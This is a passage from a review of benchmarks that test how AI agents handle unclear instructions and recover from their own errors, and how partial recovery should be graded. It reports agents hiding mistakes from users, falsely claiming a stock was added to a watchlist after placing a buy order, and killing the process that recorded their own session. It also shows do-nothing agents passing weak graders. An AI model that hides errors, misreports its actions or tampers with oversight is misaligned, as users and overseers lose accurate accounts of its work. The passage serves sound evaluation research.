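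*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by running tests after every turn. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 72 bug-fixing tasks. Fifty involve one bug and allow five turns. The other 22 involve two linked bugs and allow eight turns, and the user mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first.

Before testing, the designers freeze a pool of facts for each task. The pool contains a precise description of the symptom, a vague one, a correct idea about the cause and a wrong one. After each turn, the simulated user answers any direct question from the agent. If there is none, it describes the most serious failure a user could see, then any missing part of the main behaviour, and finally any unusual case that still fails. The simulated user has the same knowledge for every agent, but its replies depend on the agent's work.

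The way the simulated user speaks can change from turn to turn. The user describes the symptom clearly or vaguely, and suggests a correct cause, a mistaken one or none. Some users drop a mistaken idea when the agent gives a good reason against it. Others keep it until the agent shows them a test result, a reproduction of the bug or the relevant code. Including mistaken users tests whether the agent can correct them.

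To make these changes realistic, Wu, Luo and colleagues labelled 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant, of which 13,530 changed code. Of those, 53% opened with a clear symptom and no cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no cause, and 19% with a clear symptom and a correct cause. Under 3% opened with a mistaken cause. The researchers drew a sequence of styles for each task, based on how developers moved between them, and used the same sequence for every agent.

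The score for a task is the length-discounted pass rate (LDPR). If all the tests pass within the turn limit K,

LDPR = (K + 1 − k) / K

where k is the number of turns used. Otherwise the score is 0. A turn in which the agent doesn't change the code counts as half a turn.

In one task, the user reports that a program can't save a generated date as JSON, a text format, and suggests an option that returns text. The agent adds the option with a fixed date format, but the tests still fail. The user then says the format has to be selectable. The agent makes it selectable, but the tests fail again. Finally, the user reports that the program still rejects calls with an argument named "pattern". The agent adds this argument and the tests pass. Passing on the third of five allowed turns gives a score of (5 + 1 − 3)/5, or 0.6. The first two versions did what the user had asked for at the time, so the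 score partly reflects how the user released the information.

Under the half-turn rule, asking a question lowers the score less than a failed attempt does. With a limit of five turns, an agent that asks one question and then fixes the bug scores 0.9. An agent that guesses correctly scores 1, and one that guesses wrongly but succeeds after a correction scores 0.8. If the guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores 0.8 + 0.2p on average, so it scores higher than asking when p is above one half. This is reasonable for code that nobody is using yet, because the user only has to send one more message after a wrong guess, but it would be a bad rule for the calendar.

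### How the ranking changes with the number of turns

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the four agents with the highest LDPR had solved by each turn.

| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | LDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 0.569 |
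| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 |

Claude Fable 5.1 led after the first turn, Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between, and GPT-6-Astra led by the eighth. No agent could have solved more than 69.4% of the tasks in the first turn, because the 22 tasks with two bugs need at least two turns.

The agents' final ranking by tasks solved means little. GPT-6-Astra solved 59 tasks, only one more than Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 55, but some of its failures were tasks it refused. Wu, Luo and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of their eleven agents, and the final success rates reliably distinguished only 5. The LDPR distinguished 17 because it also uses the number of turns.

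The early gap is larger. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 23 tasks in the first turn and GPT-6-Astra solved 9. Of the tasks left after that turn, GPT-6-Astra went on to solve 50 of 63 (79%), Grok-4.6 solved 76%, Claude Opus 5 solved 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 65%. These rates measure recovery better than the overall scores do, but they still favor agents with a weak first turn, which have more easy tasks left to solve.

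The user's behavior also affected the results. On the 50 single-bug tasks, GPT-6-Astra's LDPR was 0.656 with a user who was always clear and right about the cause, but 0.580 with the changing user. Claude Opus 5's LDPR fell by only 0.020, and Kimi-K3's rose by 0.042. A test with an ideal user would therefore overrate some agents more than others.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran five models on 58 tasks from SWE-Together. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where none of the user's requests depended on something that happened during the work. On the 23 tasks with such requests, GPT-6 Sol ranked fourth and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first. Each model ran each task only once, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

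In UserSWE, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol took turns writing the simulated user's messages and reviewing them, and both were also among the agents tested. Test results largely decide whether a task is solved, although the framework can accept a rewritten test. But an agent may follow messages from its own model more easily, and the reported results don't rule this out.

### Corrections made by editing the code

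The simulated users in all three benchmarks correct the agent only through messages, but real developers can also edit the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found such edits in 59% of the SWE-chat sessions it analysed. An agent that doesn't notice an edit may continue from an outdated idea of what the files contain.

Tan and colleagues tested this with small edits that look plausible but conflict with the task. When the agent opens the relevant code, the simulated user changes a few lines and sends a message about the change, up to three times per run. Before the experiment, Tan and colleagues checked that each edit would make the code's tests fail even with the correct fix added on top of it.

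User edits that conflicted with the task lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Edits that agreed with the task made almost no difference, so the interruption itself was not the main problem. Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without the edits. In 63% of these runs, the agent had left the user's conflicting code in place.

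Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help. Tan and colleagues tested four models with and without a message about the edit, and three did slightly worse with it. The user is always wrong in the main test, so it measures whether an agent notices and resists a bad change. An agent could do well by undoing every change the user makes, so a complete test would also need edits that correct the agent's mistakes.

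## Undoing an action taken in error

Repairing a mistaken action is separate from finishing the task. In the meeting example, the agent repairs its mistake by moving Sam Ortiz's meeting back to Wednesday and finishes the task by moving Sam Weber's meeting to Friday. An agent can do either without the other, so a test has to score them separately.

Repair also differs from starting again. Test designers can restore a saved copy of the calendar and let the agent try again, but this is rarely possible with a real calendar. Restarting is also wasteful. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) took 83 failed runs by a desktop agent, EvoCUA-32B, and compared a full restart with resuming from an earlier point in the run, such as the step before the error. For the same number of retries, resuming solved more tasks, though the gap narrowed as the retries increased.

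In that experiment, the researchers restored the earlier state themselves. A deployed agent has to do this with its ordinary tools, starting from whatever its mistakes have left behind. Recovery-Bench, released by Letta (2025), starts agents in a similar position, with the files and edits left by earlier failed attempts.

### Saved errors and four levels of help

SecondChance, the benchmark that Dokme and colleagues released in November 2026, gives every agent the same mistakes to repair. Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks, and a program searched their runs for changes that departed from the reference solution. It searched the successful runs too, because an agent can pass a task's check despite an earlier error. The researchers selected 129 errors and saved the state immediately after each one, along with the history up to that point. An agent that continues from a saved state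 starts with exactly one error that the program could detect.

Thirty-eight of these errors come from τ²-bench, where the agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank and GPT-4.1 plays the customer. Another 37 come from BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), where the user's requests follow a fixed script, and 54 come from AppWorld, where the agent works alone. In one τ²-bench error, the agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool returns a success message.

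Each agent continues from each saved state four times, with a different level of help each time:

| Help | What the agent learns about the error |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the ordinary history |
| Notice | An earlier action was a mistake |
| Location | Which action it was |
| Repair plan | What the action changed, how to undo it if a way is known, and when to involve the user |

Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. For 57 errors, they found a series of permitted actions that fixed the error when run on the saved state. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available action could produce the right result. Whether the other 57 can be fixed remains unknown. Without these labels, an evaluator could not distinguish an agent that missed a fix from one that had no fix available.

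### What counts as a complete recovery

For a recovery to count as complete, the error must be gone at the end of the run, the agent must not have damaged anything it was supposed to leave alone, and the original task must be finished. In τ²-bench, the agent must also achieve what the user asked for in the conversation, follow the company's policy, make no false claims, and tell the user about the error, either before or after repairing it.

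Under this rule, an agent that put Sam Ortiz's meeting back and moved Sam Weber's would still fail if it never mentioned the mistake. An agent that put Ortiz's meeting back and admitted the mistake, but reported that it couldn't move Weber's, would get a lower grade, "correction only". An agent that moved Weber's meeting but left Ortiz's on Friday would fail, even if the user was satisfied.

Code checks the final state, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, judges the conversation. Qwen3-235B is also one of the agents under test, but the runs it judges don't identify the model that produced them. Two of the researchers checked its 60 answers on ten conversations and agreed with all of them.

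### What the agents achieved

Few of the 5,760 attempts by twelve models ended in a complete recovery. GPT-6.1-sol, which was not run on AppWorld, did best, recovering from 12 of 75 errors (16%) unaided and 20 (27%) with a repair plan. All of its recoveries were among the 37 errors with a known fix, where its rates were 32% and 54%. Its overall rates therefore partly reflect errors that may have no fix, but even with a plan, it failed to recover from nearly half of the errors known to be fixable.

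In the table, the first number in each cell is how many runs repaired the error, and the second is how many were complete recoveries.

| Help | GPT-6.1-sol, τ²-bench (38 runs) | Other 11 models, τ²-bench (417 runs) | All 12 models, BFCL (444 runs) | 10 open-weight models, AppWorld (538 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 8 / 7 |
| Notice | 11 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 11 / 11 |
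| Location | 14 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 8 / 8 |
| Repair plan | 16 / 13 | 38 / 4 | 72 / 37 | 25 / 18 |

Many agents repaired the error and then failed to finish the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B repaired 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors (26%) but didn't achieve the user's goal in any of those ten runs, so it completed no recovery. Dokme and colleagues ran each of the 18 fixable τ²-bench errors three times. Llama-3.3-70B repaired the error in 34 of these 54 runs and again completed no recovery. GPT-6.1-sol completed 44 recoveries from the same starting points, so most of the tasks could be finished.

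Other agents finished the task without undoing the error, as in the 40 AppWorld runs mentioned earlier. Even with a repair plan, agents left the error in place in 14 of their 32 successful AppWorld runs. GPT-5.5, which Dokme and colleagues tested only in the repeated runs, passed the τ²-bench task check in 36 of 54 unaided runs without repairing any errors. Judged by its success rate alone, it would seem to cope well with mistakes.

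A control experiment on 18 of the BFCL errors helps show where the difficulty lies. Ten open-weight models each continued from all 18 errors under several conditions, for 180 runs per condition.

| Condition | Error repaired at the end | Task finished |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 3 |
| Repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Plan listing the exact tool calls | 74 | 33 |
| Test program makes the repair | 163 | 83 |
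| Clean start, with no error | not applicable | 64 |

The models could often do the tasks once the error was removed, so the error was a major obstacle. Even when the agent had a list of the exact calls needed to undo the error, most runs ended with it still in place, so finding the repair was only part of the problem.

### Knowing about an error and acting on it

Telling most models that there was an error, or even where it was, made little difference. This may be partly because the notice states that "an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake" but doesn't include an instruction to do anything about it.

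Telling the agent where the error was helped more in a test whose hints also told it to fix the error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long desktop tasks. Each agent was returned to its own failed runs, at points up to 25 steps after the error. Dokme and colleagues cite this benchmark by an earlier name, CUA-Recovery. The three strongest agents, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, together recovered from 18% of these points unaided, 24% when told that there was an error, and 37% when also told its location and type. The three weaker agents gained less than five percentage points each from knowing the location, so a model's ability matters as well as the wording of the hint. This fits the results on τ²-bench, where GPT-6.1-sol was the only model that benefited from being told that there was an error or where it was.

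Bang and colleagues tested the effect of an instruction more directly. They took successful desktop runs, had a copy of the same model steer each one off course, and then let the agent continue, either with or without an instruction to restore the earlier state. The instruction raised the success rate by about 18 points on average.

However, their rates for repair without an instruction are probably too low. After the agent stops, a program replays the remaining actions of the original run, so the agent passes only if it stops in exactly the earlier state. An agent that undoes the mistake and then continues the task fails. This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 27% when it could take at most two steps to 6% when it could take ten.

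The environment also affects whether an agent can recover. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents overlooked their error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because the desktop gave them less feedback on whether a fix had worked.

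Telling agents where an error is doesn't ensure recovery either. When an error in the desktop tasks had spread from one app to another, unaided agents went back to the first app in only 33% of runs. When told the error's location, they went back in 93% of runs but recovered in only 9%. Hu and colleagues also found that no agent recovered unaided 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of it was no longer in the agent's view. The three strongest agents account for only 19 of those 180 cases, so the evidence for a sudden collapse in recovery at that point is weak.

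### Silence, lost repairs and permanent errors

Most agents in SecondChance rarely told the user about the error unless they were given a repair plan. Across the other three levels of help, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of its runs on the fixable τ²-bench errors. No other model did so in more than 6%, even though agents at two of those levels were told that they had made a mistake.

With the repair plan, many more agents told the user about the error, but they did not always fix it. gpt-oss-20b, when given a plan, disclosed the error in 61% of runs and repaired it in none. In 26% of the runs where it never fixed the error, it made further changes to the affected item, such as switching on roaming for the wrong line again. A user who hears an agent admit a mistake may reasonably assume that the agent is fixing it, so a test that scored only disclosure would reward some misleading runs.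 The disclosure rates are less certain than the repair rates because nobody has checked the model's judgments of disclosure against human ones.

Agents repaired the error in 84 BFCL runs with a plan, but later undid the repair in 13 of them. The same happened in 4 of 58 such runs in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In the control experiment, agents undid the test program's own repair in 20 of 180 runs. A grader therefore has to check for the error at the end of the run, even if the agent fixed it earlier.

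Dokme and colleagues traced how long 30 of the BFCL errors remained fixable. Nine could not be fixed once the agent had taken the mistaken action. The agent could still have fixed another 14 at the end of its original run, and the remaining seven were unclear.

In one case where the error was permanent, the user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, so the records can't return to their earlier state. A real customer would probably accept a cancelled order and an apology. "Impossible" here means that the agent can't restore the exact state the grader requires, which is a stricter standard than leaving the user no worse off.

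A grader can also miss permanent damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes an agent that killed the process recording its own session, but the task still counted as solved.

### Telling the user or asking first

The policies in τ²-bench don't require an agent to disclose its errors. Dokme and colleagues added that requirement because they consider disclosure part of a good recovery. The requirement has little effect on their totals. They reviewed 279 conversations in which the agent had repaired the error and passed the automatic checks. They rejected six and left another 17 undecided because it was unclear whether the agent had told the user.

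Whether the agent must ask permission matters much more. Dokme and colleagues also scored the runs under a stricter rule, consent-first, that requires the agent to disclose the error and get the user's explicit agreement before repairing it. This reduced the number of complete recoveries among the 279 runs from 157 to 93. The table shows the effect on GPT-6.1-sol, which made 54 runs at each level of help.

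| Help | Complete recoveries, main rule | Complete recoveries, consent-first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 |
| Notice | 27 | 7 |
| Location | 32 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 44 | 43 |

Each extra piece of help improves the result under the main rule. Under the consent-first rule, a notice makes the result slightly worse, and giving the error's location makes it much worse, because an agent that knows where the error is tends to fix it immediately. The repair plan tells the agent to explain the error and ask first, so its high score under the consent-first rule mostly shows that GPT-6.1-sol follows that instruction.

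Dokme and colleagues defend their main rule by arguing that a repair only restores the user's own data and that asking adds an extra turn. In the main experiment, GPT-6.1-sol asked first when it had a plan, and its complete recoveries then took a median of 15 model calls, compared with 11 without a plan. The argument works for switching off roaming on the user's own phone line, but it is weaker for the calendar, where moving Sam Ortiz's meeting back sends him another email. The user might prefer to phone him first, or to leave the meeting on Friday now that he has agreed to it. An agent should probably ask when a repair affects other people, and otherwise fix the error and report it.

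Researchers could base such a rule on what people want. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) generated 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, then asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans. The same method could show when users want an agent to ask before it repairs something.

### When the agent can't tell whether an action went through

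In the errors discussed so far, the agent did something wrong. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which the agent does the right thing but doesn't find out that it worked. For example, an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it retries the charge, the customer pays twice.

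Sah and colleagues ran each task with and without such a fault, which lets them separate recovery from general ability:

conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the run without the fault succeeds

The main experiment paired each fault-free run with a run that had a fault. Two small Llama models succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 fault-free runs (84%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, the run with the fault also succeeded, a conditional recovery rate of 47%. When the agent simply retried failed calls, 53% of runs produced a duplicate, such as a second payment. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, with a conditional recovery rate of about 21% using the same retry method.

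The rate depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On four tasks that the newer models attempted with simple retries, it was 77% when the fault came before the change, 0% when it came partway through and 43% when it came just after. Retrying is safe if nothing has happened yet, but it can't clean up a half-finished change.

The most effective remedy was to have every server recognise and ignore repeated requests. The newer models' success rate was 97% with this in place, up from 33% when only some servers could do it. A low score on UndoBench may therefore reflect the tools more than the agent's judgment. Despite the benchmark's name, the main experiment also measures whether agents avoid duplicates, and an agent that refunded a second payment would apparently still fail.

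### From agents' own errors to misread instructions

None of these benchmarks was designed to study unclear instructions. UndoBench, Lost in Recovery and the desktop tests have no simulated user to say what the instruction meant. In Lost in Recovery, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 forbids asking for clarification. Hu and colleagues sorted their 619 failures by cause. The agent had misunderstood the aim of the task in only 3.9% of them, and had worked on the wrong range or set of items in another 8.1%. Some of these errors had nothing to do with unclear wording. For example, an agent that needed the most recent tax return opened the one for 2023, although the 2024 return was visible on the same page.

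SecondChance comes closer, because in 17 of its 18 fixable τ²-bench errors the agent changed the wrong item, much as an agent might move the wrong Sam's meeting. But Dokme and colleagues classified the errors by effect, not cause. They also tried to exclude reasonable choices by judging doubtful actions on what the agent knew at the time. If a request fits both Sams equally well and the agent picks Sam Ortiz, that standard might not count the choice as an error. The collection therefore probably contains few errors caused by ambiguous instructions.

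This makes the unaided results a poor guide to how well agents recover from misread instructions. An agent that has switched on roaming for the wrong line may be able to find the right number in its records, but one that has moved Sam Ortiz's meeting may have no evidence of a mistake until the user objects.

Once the user objects, the cause of the error matters less. A user who says "No, Sam Weber" shows the agent which action was wrong, as the location does in SecondChance, and also gives the right name, but doesn't say that Sam Ortiz's meeting has to go back. The tested models' weak results when given the location suggest that many of them would move Sam Weber's meeting without moving Sam Ortiz's back. They might do better, because a user's objection is a clearer call to act than a note about a past mistake.

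A direct test of whether an agent can undo a mistaken action would start with a calendar request that has two valid readings and let the agent act on the wrong one. The simulated user would then object. The grader would compare the whole calendar with the one the user wanted and check what the agent had told the user.

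## Grading partial recovery

A grader that compares calendars and reads what the agent told the user needs a rule for turning its findings into a score. The choice of rule matters most when an agent has only partly recovered. Two runs with the same score can differ in how much damage remains, how much work the user has to do, and how honest the agent is about its error.

### Three runs of the meeting request

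In each of these runs, the user writes "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday" and means Sam Weber. The agent searches for "Sam", sees both meetings, finds a free hour on Friday, moves Sam Ortiz's meeting there and replies "Done." The user, who can't see the calendar, adds "Sam Weber, to be clear." From here the runs differ:

- Unrepaired: the agent moves Sam Weber's meeting to another free hour on Friday and replies "Done" again. Sam Ortiz's meeting stays on Friday.
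- Silent: the agent asks whether three o'clock suits the user, who says yes. It then moves Sam Ortiz's meeting back to Wednesday and Sam Weber's to Friday, but never mentions the mistake.
- Unfinished: the agent moves Sam Ortiz's meeting back and tells the user what went wrong, but doesn't move Sam Weber's.

The unrepaired run is clearly worse than the silent one, apart from the extra question. It is debatable whether the silent run is better than the unfinished one. The silent run's calendar is right, but Sam Ortiz has two contradictory emails that the user doesn't know about.

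### The end-state check

The simplest rule gives a run a score of 1 if its final state matches the reference state and 0 otherwise. If the grader compares the whole calendar, only the silent run passes. If it compares only Sam Weber's meeting, the unrepaired run also passes.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten benchmarks and found the narrower check in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, where an agent can do extra harm that the grader doesn't check for. The audit covered task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability under test, and outcome validity, which means that a passing score shows the agent really completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

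τ-bench compares the whole database, but in some of its tasks the right outcome is no change at all. For example, a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader expects an unchanged database and no particular text, so an agent that returns an empty response passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% of the GPT-4o agent. Its pass^k was also 38% for every k, since it passes the same tasks every time. An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better, with 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail ones, because a few tasks only require a piece of text that the grader finds by searching the agent's messages.

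The reward can't distinguish a well-explained refusal from silence, though GPT-4o's successes may still be genuine. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a do-nothing agent alongside the other scores. A test that starts after an error is less prone to this problem, because an agent that does nothing leaves the error uncorrected.

### Checkpoints and weighted rubrics

A checkpoint score gives partial credit:

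checkpoint score = intermediate goals met / all intermediate goals

Suppose the designers take three goals from the original task: find Sam Weber's meeting, find a free hour on Friday, and move the meeting there. The unrepaired and silent runs both score 3/3. The unfinished run scores 2/3, because its agent met the first two goals before it made the mistake. An agent that moved Sam Ortiz's meeting and then stopped would also score 2/3, so the unfinished run gets no credit for putting the meeting back and admitting the error. Goals drawn from an error-free run usually have this flaw, because such a run contains no repair.

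*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) grades desktop runs in finer detail. For each step, a judge decides which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. This could show where a recovery began, but only if the list of subgoals includes undoing the error.

A weighted rubric can include repair and honesty, and it makes the designers decide how much each is worth. Wu, Zhao and colleagues grade SWE-Together this way:

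score = Σ w_g × I[g met]

Here w_g is the weight of goal g, the weights add up to 1, and I is 1 if the agent met the goal and 0 if it didn't. Suppose finishing the task is worth 0.6, restoring Sam Ortiz's meeting 0.2 and telling the user 0.2. The unrepaired run then scores 0.6, the silent run 0.8 and the unfinished run 0.4. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the runs score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The silent run beats the unfinished one whenever finishing is worth more than telling the user, and the two tie when those weights are equal. No set of weights is neutral, so designers should at least fix them before they see any runs. In SWE-Together, a model writes the rubric once per task, and a judge then applies it unchanged to every agent, deciding whether each goal was met and citing evidence.

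A rubric can also include goals that the grader can't observe. Wu, Zhao and colleagues scored the reference solutions from the original coding sessions, and only 73 of 93 reached the pass mark of 0.85. About 35% of the goals that these solutions missed concerned the process, such as explaining the change to the user, which code alone can't show. The rest were missed because some reference solutions captured only part of the work or because the developers' code had real faults. In the meeting example, a grader that saw only the final calendar would not credit any agent for telling the user. Under the second set of weights, the unfinished run's score would then fall from 0.8 to 0.4, below that of the silent run.

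A pass mark discards much of the partial credit again, and how the grader applies it can change a ranking. Suppose an agent scores 1.0 and 0.7 in two attempts at a task, and only the first attempt passes. If the grader averages the scores first, the result is 0.85 and the task counts as solved. The task counts as half solved if the grader counts passing attempts, and as unsolved if both attempts must pass. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tie at 58% when the grader counts passing attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 58% to 55% when the grader averages first, and GPT-5.5 leads by 48% to 46% when both attempts must pass.

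### Discounts for turns and questions

Some rules also subtract credit for taking up the user's time. With a limit of five turns and each question counted as half a turn, the silent run takes 2.5 turns and scores 0.7 under UserSWE's length-discounted pass rate.

The unrepaired run takes two turns, so it scores 0.8 if the grader checks only Sam Weber's meeting. That is higher than the silent run's score, so the discount makes an incomplete check worse. Even with a complete check, the discount lowers the score as much for a question that prevents harm as for one that wastes time. An agent that used another turn to ask permission before emailing Sam Ortiz again would drop from 0.7 to 0.6.

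### Separate scores with no total

The last option is to report each result separately. SWE-Together counts how much steering the agent needed and reports this as User Correction, which doesn't affect the rubric score. The table shows the three runs scored under each rule.

| Grading rule | Unrepaired | Silent | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state, Sam Weber's meeting only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| End state, whole calendar | 0 | 1 | 0 |
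| Checkpoints from the original task | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rubric that favours finishing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rubric that favours repair and honesty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Turn discount, Sam Weber's meeting only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Turn discount, whole calendar | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Separate: task finished | yes | yes | no |
| Separate: wrong meeting restored | no | yes | yes |
| Separate: user told of the error | no | no | yes |
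| Separate: user's messages after the request | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each run ranks first under at least one rule. None would count as a complete recovery under Dokme and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to finish the task, fix the error and tell the user.

Separate scores don't produce a ranking, so readers may supply their own weights or quote whichever number suits them. But separate scores preserve details that are lost in any total, and a company that cares more about honesty than speed can weight them accordingly later. That makes them the best of these options for research on recovery. A benchmark that needs a single number could report the share of complete recoveries, with the separate scores beneath it.

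### τ-bench's reward against users' own judgments

An evaluation can also ask users whether a run succeeded. In the Carnegie Mellon study of τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer and then answer a survey about whether the agent had completed their task. Participants could answer that the agent had failed, made some progress, completed the task, exceeded expectations, or clearly explained that a policy prevented it from completing the task.

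Across 495 conversations, users' ratings were only weakly related to the reward. Users judged 70.6% of the zero-reward runs successful. They judged 33% of the full-reward runs unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves at most 67% judged successful. Ratings of efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups. Cramér's V between the users' verdicts and the reward was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

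Refusals may explain part of the disagreement. When users said that a policy had blocked their request, the run received full reward 81% of the time, as it should if the agent was right to refuse. But this survey answer begins with "No", so the 33% may include many correct refusals.

The reward has other faults. The study used a version of τ-bench with the problems that Zhu and colleagues describe. The reward is also accurate only if the user asks for exactly what the hidden instruction contains. If a person forgets or changes a detail, an agent that does as they ask can leave the database in the wrong state.

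Users can misjudge an agent's success for different reasons. They may not know what the policy allows, so an agent that grants a forbidden refund can please the customer and still deserve a score of zero. They may also judge the agent by what they hoped for. In the τ-bench task about Mei Davis, the agent gets full reward for processing only the return, but someone playing Mei could fairly answer "Partially" because she also wanted an exchange.

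In the meeting example, the user would probably call both the unrepaired and silent runs successful, because they had been told that the meeting had moved. They would rate the unfinished run worst, although it is the only one in which they learned of the mistake. Grading by satisfaction alone would therefore favour agents that hide their errors. The reward shows whether the records match the designers' answer, while the survey measures customer satisfaction. When the two results conflict, someone has to read the conversation to find out why.

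### Tests that reject valid work

An end-state check can also fail a run in which the agent made no mistake. Suppose the reference calendar has Sam Weber's meeting at two o'clock on Friday, but the user has no preference about the time and the agent picks three. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every valid end state, which is easy for a calendar with a few free hours. Nobody can list every correct version of a program, so coding benchmarks run tests on the agent's code instead. Developers usually write those tests around their own solution, and the tests may depend on details that no user mentioned.

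Web tasks have a similar problem. Wu, Luo and colleagues cite *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025), in which rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs an expert judged successful.

In UserSWE, the model that judges each turn can propose a rewritten test. In one task, the agent had to write a function that converts a battery's voltage into a percentage. The original test called the function by the name in the maintainer's solution, so it failed when the agent chose another name. The agent's code passed the rewritten test, which found the function by the form of its input and kept every expected value, such as 50% for a reading of 3811.

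A rewritten test counts only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's code passes it and still passes the tests for existing features.
2. The original, unfixed code fails it.
3. A reviewer from a different model family agrees that it still requires the behaviour the user asked for.

The judge proposed at least one rewrite in 14.6% of the runs, and 51.2% of the proposals were accepted. Of the 62 rejected proposals, 47 failed the first condition, 6 the second and 9 the third. These figures imply about 65 accepted proposals in 792 runs, so rewritten tests affected at most about 8% of the results.

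The second condition is a weak check when the agent has added a new function, because the unfixed code doesn't contain that function and will fail almost any test of it, whatever values the test expects. Catching a test that is too easy then depends mostly on the reviewer's judgment. Even so, a rewritten test that someone can run and inspect is better evidence than a model's statement that two programs do the same thing.

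### Starting from the agent's own earlier work

A grader that scores only the current request can miss an error's later effects. Suppose the user's next message is "Add my assistant to Friday's meeting with Sam." The calendar has one such meeting after the silent run but two after the unrepaired run, so in the second case the agent may pick the wrong one again.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*, compared these two starting points in coding. Their benchmark has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in all. In each round, the user adds, corrects or replaces a requirement, and the tests cover everything still in force. In the main condition, the agent keeps building on its own code, and the run stops at the first failed round. A task with N rounds then scores

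(1/N) × Σ r_i

where r_i is 1 if at least one of four attempts passes every round up to round i. In the comparison condition, the agent gets a single attempt at each round, starting from a correct solution to all the earlier ones. The table shows the three agents that did best on their own code.

| Agent | Building on its own code | Starting from correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 |
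| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 13 agents when it started from correct code, but came third when it had to build on its own code. An agent's earlier work can make a later task harder. In the tenth round of one data-processing project, for example, the user asks for a change to a field in a file. This is a small edit if the existing code is correct, but an agent working on its own code may also have to deal with leftovers from a format that the user replaced in round five.

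But part of the gap between the two scores comes from the stopping rule, so the gap doesn't measure this damage directly. An agent with an independent 75% chance of passing each round of a nine-round task would score about 65 in the main condition, even if its earlier code caused no trouble. The observed gaps are larger, which could be due to damage or to hard rounds that stop all four attempts.

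Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from correct code. However, the agents seem never to have attempted most of those rounds. Each run stops at its first failure, and its later rounds automatically count as zero. There were 21,234 failed rounds but only about 3,300 failing runs, so more than four fifths of the failed rounds must be these later ones. The 57% is therefore weak evidence of how often earlier mistakes made a round unsolvable.

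The stopping rule also prevents any measurement of recovery, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. They decided against letting agents continue after a failure because later results would reflect both the difficulty of the new request and the damage from earlier failures. They recommend a separate test for recovery. Such a test could give the agent the same next request twice, once from its own faulty state and once from a correct state. The difference in results would estimate the effect of the unrepaired error.

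### How far to trust a model as judge

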